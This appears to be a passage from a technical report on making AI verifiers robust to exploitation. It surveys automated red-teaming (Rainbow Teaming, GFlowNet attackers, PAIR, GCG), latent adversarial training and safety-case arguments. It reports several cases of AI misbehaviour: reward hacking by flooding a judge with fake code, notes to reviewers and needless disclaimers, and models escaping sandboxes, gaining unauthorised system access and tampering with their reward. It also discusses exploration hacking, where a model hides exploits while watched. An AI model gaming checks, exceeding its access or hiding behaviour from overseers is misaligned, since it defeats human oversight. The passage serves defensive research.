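1. Choose descriptors, which are the features along which the attacks should differ, and build a grid with one cell for each combination. The rows could be exploit classes and the columns kinds of maths problem.
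2. Write some initial attacks, score each by how highly the verifier rates it, and put it in the cell that matches its features.
3. Pick an attack from the grid at random and mutate it, for example by having a language model rewrite it.
4. Score the new attack and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring attack, put the new attack there. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

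A new attack only has to beat the current one in its own cell. Suppose the best list scores 0.9 and the best answer with a missing unit scores 0.2. A mutation that raises the missing-unit score to 0.3 survives, whereas an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would abandon missing units in favour of lists.

Weak attacks can also lead to strong ones elsewhere in the grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this search to find trivia questions that a chat model answers wrongly. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. It needed a stronger model to supply the right answers, much as checkability training needed an answer key.

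### A second search against the hardened model

Rainbow Teaming is mainly used to find prompts that make a chat model give harmful answers. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Unlike MAP-Elites, the search chooses the target cell first, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model then rewrites an existing prompt to fit that cell. Another language model judges whether the new prompt or the cell's current one drew the more harmful answer from the chat model, and the search keeps that prompt.

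After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid succeeded. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids, and kept the other three grids for testing. They then ran the whole search again on the hardened model:

| Test | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
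| 300 prompts from the three held-out grids | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The 0.3% success rate is weak evidence about untried attacks, because the held-out prompts came from the same search against the same unhardened model as the training prompts and covered the same 100 cells. The new search, which could react to the training, had a success rate more than a hundred times higher. Still, the training made exploits substantially harder to find. With the same number of steps, the same attacker's success rate fell from 92% to 39%.

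PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt until it works, is the only attack in the table not used in training. It had mostly failed even before the hardening, so the drop in its success rate to 0% is weak evidence of broader robustness. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to make the model more robust, but they ran only one.

Their experiments also show that a full grid can contain very little variety. The search normally discards a mutated prompt that is too similar to the one it came from. Without this filter, 99% of the prompts succeeded, but many were near-copies that the search had reused across cells. Overlap between the prompts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A verifier trained on such a grid would see only a few distinct exploits, even though they carried many different labels.

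### Attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues tried to get variety without a grid. They used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a training method that makes a model produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the output with the highest reward. The reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x)=h(x)^{1/\beta}\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

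where $h(x)$ is the probability, averaged over several answers, that a safety classifier gives to the answer being harmful, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. (The average is geometric.) The second factor discourages gibberish. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, and with equally natural text, the prover in the two-exploit example would weight lists by $0.9^{10}$ and lost units by $0.8^{10}$. It would write lists 76% of the time and lost units 24% of the time, so the next verifier would see both.

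The balance between success and variety was very sensitive to $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Lee and colleagues therefore collected all the good prompts the attacker found during training and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. About 85% of the new attacker's prompts worked against Gemma-2b-it. Against the ten other chat models, the success rate ranged from 23% to 77% and averaged about 50%.

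They then made six copies of Gemma-2b-it and trained each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attack method. The copy trained on the varied prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other five copies could withstand the varied prompts. The second result is more informative, because two of the other reinforcement-learning attackers were easy to resist. One repeated a single prompt, and the other had found no working prompt for this model.

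Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that the GFlowNet attacker also gets stuck on exploits that are easy to find. Many of its prompts were variations on locating somebody's home address. To fix this, they train the chat model to refuse the attacks found so far, restart the attacker from its original weights, and repeat the process for five rounds. Old exploits no longer get reward, so each new attacker has to find different ones. At the end, they train a fresh copy of the chat model on the attacks from all the rounds. This is very close to ordinary adversarial training, except that the rounds mainly serve to produce a varied set of attacks.

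When Yun and colleagues attacked a model hardened on the plain GFlowNet prompts, 31.28% of the new method's prompts succeeded. In the reverse test, 0.07% did. They also averaged the share of attacks blocked across all the attack methods and four chat models:

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
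| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with five rounds of retraining | 99.7% |

Each average includes attacks from the method that supplied the training prompts, so it partly measures protection against familiar attacks. The 91.0% also masked the weakness revealed by the 31.28%, and the 99.7% could mask a similar one. Yun and colleagues report that the variety of the prompts stopped growing after five rounds, and conclude that a few rounds are enough to cover the possible attacks. But every attacker started from the same small model, so the variety may have stopped growing because that model could not produce more kinds of prompts.

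Neither study repeated its search against the finished model, so neither has a figure comparable to the 39% for Rainbow Teaming. Training this kind of attacker also remains difficult. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) write that GFlowNets are notorious for unstable training and for collapsing onto a few outputs, and that noisy rewards make the collapse worse. Their method compares attacks in pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate the total reward of all possible attacks, and it ignores some rewards that are probably noise. A sneaky prover would face the same problem if its verifier's scores varied from one reading to the next.

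### Populations of opponents

Another way to get variety is to train against many attackers at once. PSRO, a game-theoretic method, does this by building a pool of strategies one at a time. Czempin and Gleave used a simpler version, training one agent, the protagonist, against a fixed number of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The protagonist and the opponents took turns learning, and each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it.

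In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents that had trained only against themselves for 25 million steps lost, on average, to an adversary trained for less than 15 million. Agents trained against larger populations of opponents generally took longer to beat. Using 80 opponents almost doubled the training the adversary needed, but it increased the defender's own training by a factor of about 80. Adversaries that kept training still eventually won on average.

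The results were better in Simple Push, a game with only a few sensible strategies. Training against two opponents made the protagonist much more robust, and using more, up to 16, made no clear difference. Adversaries had to train for at least as long as the protagonist to beat it, and their attacks were still fairly weak after training twice as long. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents a defender needs depends mainly on the number of high-level strategies in the game. If so, a population of adversaries would help a verifier that reads a narrow answer format much more than one that reads free-form reasoning, even though the first kind needs the help less.

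They also argue that a new adversary will probably resemble one of the opponents because it learns in a similar way. That is a good reason to expect protection against more attackers of the same kind, but not against a person or a different search method. For a verifier, a population of provers built on different base models would probably be more useful than 80 copies of one prover with different random seeds.

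### Attacks on internal activations

All the methods so far have to find an exploit before anyone can train against it. Latent adversarial training avoids this by attacking the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Let $f_\theta$ be the early layers, which turn an input $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the later layers, which turn the activations into an output. The objective is

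$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right output for input $x_i$ and $\delta_i$ is a change to the activations. The only difference from adversarial training on images is that $\delta_i$ comes after the early layers instead of before them.

A developer could take the wrong solution to the cookie problem that ends at 4.5, find a small change in activations that would make the verifier accept it, and train the verifier to reject it despite the change. Nobody has to write a solution that causes the change. If many different exploits have similar effects inside the network, this training could also protect against exploits that nobody has found. However, no input could produce some of these activation changes, and a real exploit may cause a larger change than $\varepsilon$ allows.

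Casper and colleagues compared this method with ordinary adversarial training on three systems. The first was an image classifier, which they tested on the 18 attack types from Kaufmann and colleagues that no norm ball describes. Neither method used these attacks in training. For each method, they plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on ordinary pictures. The area under the curve improved 68% more with latent training than with ordinary adversarial training. Most networks trained on small pixel changes became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks.

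The second system, a classifier that judges whether a passage describes somebody getting injured, resembles a verifier, so its result is the most relevant here. The test attacks were passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. This was also the weakest result, as latent training improved the area under the curve by only 1.1% more than the alternative, which attacked the word embeddings at the network's input.

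The third was a chat model in which the researchers had planted hidden triggers, phrases that make it produce nonsense. Latent training removed the triggers better than the alternative with one dataset and worse with another, and with some settings both methods made the planted behaviour harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that the results depend on which layer the attack changes. They chose the layer by comparing accuracy on ordinary and attacked inputs, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the choice.

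A later version aims the attack at a particular bad output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, looked for the changes that push a chat model towards a harmful answer, and trained it to refuse despite them. These are the attack success rates for Llama3-8B:

| Attack | Before training | Refusal training only | Refusal training with internal attacks |
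|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (search for trigger words) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (search guided by gradients) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training included none of the five attack methods listed below the direct request, yet the model trained with internal attacks resisted all of them better than the model given only refusal training. This is some of the best evidence that hardening can protect against attack families outside the training set, but it has three limits. The internal attacks also changed the word representations at the input, so the improvement cannot be attributed to latent training alone. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.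 Finally, none of the attacks was designed to beat this defence. Sheshadri and colleagues found the model fairly hard to fool by hand, but a harmful request framed as a question about school history still worked.

They also tested the method on five models with planted triggers, without using the triggers in training. A separate model scored the answers that each trigger produced, giving safer answers higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and +2.5 when latent attacks were added. A planted trigger is a good stand-in for an exploit that nobody knows about, although the researchers had to know roughly what the harmful answers would look like. This condition is easy to meet for a verifier, because the bad output is always a high score for a wrong solution.

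### Axes that nobody named

Unlike latent training, a grid needs a list of attack types. Mouret and Clune describe the space that their method explores as "user-defined", and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen features determine which kinds of variety their search favours. If the designer doesn't include a row for lost units, the search will not keep a weak attack just because it drops a unit. A full grid would then show only that the search covered the exploits its designer could already name.

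Named categories can still be useful. When Li and colleagues hardened Omni-Judge, sampling the attack strings evenly from nine classes protected it much better against strings from other model families than random sampling did.

One reply to the objection is to learn the descriptors from data, for example by grouping attacks according to the activations they cause in the verifier. This could reveal groups that no designer would have thought of. But if a verifier ignores units, "6" and "6 dozen" may cause nearly the same activations, and the grouping would put the correct answer and the exploit together. To avoid this, a separate model could supply the descriptors, but Yun and colleagues found that prompts can look varied by this kind of measure and still fall into a few categories of harm. They switched to a safety classifier's categories, which people had also named.

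The other reply is to withhold part of the grid and see whether the protection reaches it. Suppose the rows of a grid are ten exploit classes and the columns are four kinds of maths problem, which gives 40 cells. The developer withholds the rows for lost units and lost signs, trains the verifier on attacks from the other 32 cells, and tests it on new attacks from every cell. The results might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

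| Attacks | Cells | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rows used in training | 32 | 60% | 3% |
| Lost unit, withheld | 4 | 60% | 55% |
| Lost sign, withheld | 4 | 60% | 12% |
| Whole grid | 40 | 60% | 9.1% |

The 9.1% for the whole grid looks like a success, but the verifier has learned almost nothing about units.

Withholding eight cells at random would make the verifier look much more robust. The chance that eight random cells include all four cells of any row is less than 1%, so the verifier would almost certainly have seen every exploit class on some kind of problem. The test would only measure whether it can recognize a familiar exploit on a new kind of problem, such as lost units in geometry after training on lost units in arithmetic. The test of Rainbow Teaming on held-out prompts was easier still, since the three held-out grids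 withheld no cells.

The search that produces the training attacks must also exclude the withheld rows. MAP-Elites mutates attacks from one cell into attacks for another, so a search over the whole grid could introduce missing units into attacks in the row for lists. Some attacks belong in two rows anyway, such as a list in which every answer lacks its unit. Rainbow Teaming does not check for this overlap, because it assigns each prompt to a cell before writing it. A developer would have to reclassify the finished attacks and remove any that use a withheld exploit.

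Five training runs, each withholding a different pair of the grid's ten attack classes, would test every class once. If the verifier withstood every class when it was withheld, that would count as only ten trials, even with thousands of attacks per class. The 95% upper bound on the share of classes that would still fool it would be $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. This bound assumes that classes missing from the grid resemble those on it. The missing classes may well be harder to defend against, since the grid includes only classes that someone has thought of.

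## How robust must a verifier be when it supplies the training reward?

A verifier that withstands every exploit class withheld from its training may still be vulnerable to classes nobody has tried. That is a serious weakness if any attacker can reach the verifier. But a verifier that supplies a training reward mainly faces the prover being trained, and an exploit does harm only if that prover finds it. The developer can also keep repairing the verifier while the prover learns, so a weaker kind of robustness may be enough.

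### Two standards of robustness

In reinforcement learning, a prover's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each possible solution to a problem. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy after $t$ steps of training, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts solution $z$ to problem $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. As before, $c(x,z)$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The on-policy error is the share of the current prover's solutions that are wrong but get accepted:

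$$\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(v,\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(1-c(x,z))\,v(x,z)\big].$$

The worst-case error is the same quantity for whichever allowed prover makes it largest:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{worst}}(v)=\max_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim s(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(1-c(x,z))\,v(x,z)\big].$$

A verifier has on-policy robustness if it rarely errs on the current prover's solutions, and worst-case robustness if it rarely errs on the solutions of any allowed prover. Suppose the cookie checker's only remaining flaw is that it accepts solutions that drop the unit, and the prover drops the unit in one of every 100,000 solutions. The on-policy error on the cookie problem is 0.001%, but the worst-case error is 100%, because an allowed prover could answer "6 dozen" every time. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness falls between the two standards because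 it covers only provers from one model family.

The on-policy error depends on the prover as well as the verifier, so it can rise while the verifier stays exactly the same.

### How training magnifies a rare error

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the prover drifts from its starting policy $\pi_0$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the policy that earns the most is

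$$\pi^*(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x)\,e^{v(x,z)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, training makes every accepted solution $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to every rejected one. Suppose a problem is too hard for the prover, so that it never writes a correct solution, and one sample in 100,000 is a false acceptance. After training,

$$\text{odds}=\frac{10^{-5}}{1-10^{-5}}\,e^{10}\approx 0.22,\qquad \text{share}=\frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx 18\%.$$

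The share depends very strongly on how far the optimisation goes:

| Factor by which training multiplies the odds | False acceptances among the prover's samples |
|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 0.001% |
| $e^5\approx 148$ | 0.15% |
| $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ | 18% |
| $e^{15}\approx 3.3$ million | 97% |

A low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence of a low rate at the end. An exploit half as common at the start still reaches 10% at $e^{10}$. To keep the final share below 1%, the starting rate would have to be under one in 2.2 million. A developer would need about 6.5 million samples with no false acceptances to establish that with 95% confidence.

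Correct solutions greatly reduce the share of false acceptances, because they earn the same reward. If the prover solves the problem in 1% of its first attempts, correct solutions outnumber false acceptances by 1,000 to 1, and training preserves that ratio. False acceptances then make up about 0.1% of samples instead of 18%. A rare exploit is most dangerous on problems that the prover can hardly solve, or where the exploit earns more reward than a correct solution. On KernelBench, which rewards speed, one exploit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times, which no legitimate program could match.

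### Catching an exploit while it is rare

The same growth gives the developer time to react. Suppose the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of $e$ between one review and the next, and at each review the developer checks 1,000 new solutions against a reliable source of truth. The first review has a 1% chance of finding the exploit. By the seventh, the chance that at least one review has found it is 99.8%, and the exploit still makes up only 0.4% of the prover's solutions. The developer can then train or patch the verifier against it, and the prover stops earning reward for it. Nobody has to list the exploit classes or find the strongest attack, because the prover finds exploits during training and the verifier only has to judge the prover's current solutions correctly.

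This is the main argument that on-policy robustness suffices, and it assumes that the mistakes made before each repair cost little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls such a setting low-stakes: a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on his definition. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the model retrains on them, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, a model that keeps retraining should lose no more than

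$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

compared with a system that behaved as intended from the start. The setting counts as low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small relative to everything at stake.

The total loss grows with $T$, but the average loss per decision shrinks. With $k=100$ and a constant factor of 1, the average is at most 10% of $\rho$ after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million. The bound is proven only for convex training losses. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so for a language model the bound is plausible but not guaranteed.

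A real verifier is also not a perfect objective. If a model that has learned the objective well still makes mistakes in a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases, the bound that Buhl and colleagues give becomes

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T).$$

The average of the second term is $\rho\varepsilon'$ however long training continues, because retraining removes only the mistakes that the verifier rejects.

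### A safety case that depends on continued training

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The training reward comes from a debate, which acts as the verifier. One model breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge settles the last point in dispute.

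The debates continue after deployment. They cover every answer and action, and the model retrains on the results every $k$ steps. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. A further copy of the model checks the paper in several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. (Repeating the check helps against errors that vary from one debate to the next, but not against a flaw that fools every debate.)

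Buhl and colleagues suppose that sabotaging the research would take at least $Z$ bad actions, and argue that the agent's error rate is too low for that many to occur in one run. For example, if $Z=10$ and the error rate is 0.1%, a run of 1,000 actions has one bad action on average. If errors were independent, only about one run in nine million would have ten or more.

Errors that serve a purpose would not be independent. An average of one bad action per run could mean ten in every tenth run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it could. They also require that separate runs cannot coordinate, because bad actions could otherwise add up across runs. They concede that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, and that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

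### Do the attacker and the prover share blind spots?

An attacker that resembles the prover could find many of the prover's exploits before the prover does. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* argues that this covers most of what matters in training, because a hacker and a trained model of the same generation that learned from similar data will tend to find the same exploits. An exploit that both miss is still a hole in the verifier, but it never earns reward. The researchers conclude that their loop suits reinforcement learning when the trained model is of the same class as the hacker. They think it can also protect against later models if developers periodically update the hacker.

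Their results on Terminal Bench fit this argument, since hardening protected much better against a stronger model's attacks than against exploits devised by people. The researchers attribute some of the human exploits to "creative leaps agents currently miss". The evidence is thin, though, because all eight human exploits tampered with the environment or its dependencies, so the comparison may reflect that kind of attack more than the difference between people and models.

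Even if the hacker and the prover share a repertoire of exploits, a short search may not uncover all of it. The hacker had at most 30 attempts at each task. An exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts has a 0.03% chance of appearing in 30, whereas a prover that writes 100,000 solutions during training has a 63% chance of producing it at least once. The hacker, however, was told to cheat and could read the test code, which makes many exploits far more likely to turn up. But the prover also changes during training, and may end up a considerably better attacker than the hacker used to harden its verifier. Training the hacker by reinforcement learning for about as long as the prover, as checkability training does, would make the two more alike.

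### An exploit that one added check stopped

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that developed during training and a repair that ended it. Gaia2 is a benchmark that tests AI agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendar and messaging. Its verifier compares the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message, with the actions that a person has marked as necessary. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's wording is equivalent.

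On 450 agent runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. The corresponding figures for a language model that judged the runs without the exact comparisons were 53% and 83%. The exact comparisons removed most of the false acceptances, but the verifier still relies on the language model wherever the answer is free text.

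Froger and colleagues found an exploit in that gap when they used an early version of the verifier as a training reward. In the search tasks, only the message with the final answer counts. The agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code in that message, which overwhelmed the judge into accepting wrong answers. In follow-up experiments, adding one check on message style, the same for all tasks, stopped the exploit. Froger and colleagues report that the check also prevented further reward hacking, but they give no rates and describe no new attack on the repaired verifier. This is good evidence that a small repair can be enough against the prover in training, but it is almost no evidence about other attackers.

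The exploit would have been very hard to predict from the 450 labelled runs. Even with no false acceptances among them, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.7%, more than 600 times the rate in the odds calculation.

This exploit was also easy to notice, because a user who asks which city most of their friends live in does not expect a reply full of code. An exploit that produces an ordinary-looking wrong answer could go unnoticed for much longer.

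### Who notices the exploit?

If reviewers miss exploits at random, the developer loses only a little time. In the example with 1,000 solutions per review, suppose reviewers recognise the exploit in only one of every five solutions that contain it. They will still almost certainly find it by the time it makes up about 2% of solutions, instead of 0.4%. But if the exploit fools reviewers every time, no number of reviews will help, and they will label solutions that use it as correct in the data for the verifier's next round of training.

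Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has responded to reward hacking quickly in one case and late in others. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw signs of reward hacking in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. In an example of how on-policy repair should work, Anthropic changed the environments (the tasks together with their verifiers) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, losing only three days of training.

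By spring, however, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

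Anthropic also gives a reason to doubt that a false acceptance in training does little harm. It reports that environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, are "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. To test this, the company trained a large model on 80 real environments known to be exploitable. In simulations where another language model simulated the computer systems, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure, some belonging to third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models all behaved better.

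The comparison with the model before training is fairly strong evidence that the exploitable environments caused the change. The exposure was extreme, though, because Anthropic chose only environments with known exploits, and the experiment does not show how much a few false acceptances in an ordinary run would matter. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the sole cause of misalignment. Still, if even part of this effect occurs in ordinary runs, $\rho$ is larger than the harm from one wrong answer, and that harm can be undone only if somebody notices the change before release. In a later assessment of that summer's security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

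### When a repair comes too late

Restoring an earlier checkpoint of a model does not undo what an agent has done to somebody else's computer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. The company has since added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs. It had to modify the classifier for training environments so that the model would not learn to evade it.

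A check of this kind has to work the first time. If it faces a million attempts and the developer will tolerate at most a 1% chance of any failure, the error rate per attempt must be below one in 100 million. Establishing that would take about 300 million test attempts without a failure, and the result would hold only for attempts like those in the test, so on-policy robustness is not enough in such a high-stakes setting.

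Buhl and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own sketch. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few errors can do unacceptable harm, and retraining after the fact cannot keep the error rate within a safe limit. They expect that judging many candidate actions before the agent carries one out would help, because the verifier would make its errors on proposals first, but they don't expect it to solve the problem completely. They also think that some very consequential work, including safety research by early, highly capable systems, could count as low-stakes under careful conditions.

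Repairing a verifier during training also depends on the prover revealing its exploits. Buhl and colleagues discuss exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce it. A prover might hold back a known exploit while the developer is watching and use it later. An ordinary prover has no reason to do this, since using the exploit earns reward immediately. Holding it back would require a model that reasons about its own training and has goals beyond the current reward.

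Low error on the prover's samples cannot rule this out. Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards, but say nobody yet knows how to get them. One of their proposals is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further, to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. A developer could test a verifier similarly by training a separate sneaky prover against it. If the new prover quickly finds an exploit that the main prover never used, the main prover either missed it or avoided it.

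A verifier is no longer repaired once it leaves training. A company may freeze it and use it to filter other models' answers or to choose the best of many. Choosing puts optimization pressure on the verifier, much as training does. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in 100,000 samples and no sample is correct, a set of 22,000 will contain at least one false acceptance about 20% of the time. A frozen verifier may also face people, newer models and attackers who can read its code. The Terminal Bench scripts that Zeng and colleagues hardened still failed against these more often than not. Hardened reward models also have trouble with kinds of attack left out of their training. For these uses, the developer has to aim for worst-case robustness against a stated threat model.

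*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to make a language model classifier robust. The researchers trained it to reject story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Contractors, some using a software tool, searched for passages that would fool the classifier, and the researchers trained it further on those passages. They measured robustness by how long a contractor needed to find a new failure. Adversarial training raised this time from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, and did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary passages. The researchers could also make the filter very strict without much effect on the quality of the stories, because a generator can always offer another continuation.

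Doubling the time an attacker needs is a real improvement, but a person would still have found several failures in an afternoon. The doubling would protect a training reward even less if it made the exploit half as common in the prover's samples. In the odds calculation, halving the exploit's frequency lowers the final share of false acceptances from 18% to 10%, and raising the exponent from 10 to 10.7 brings the share back to 18%.
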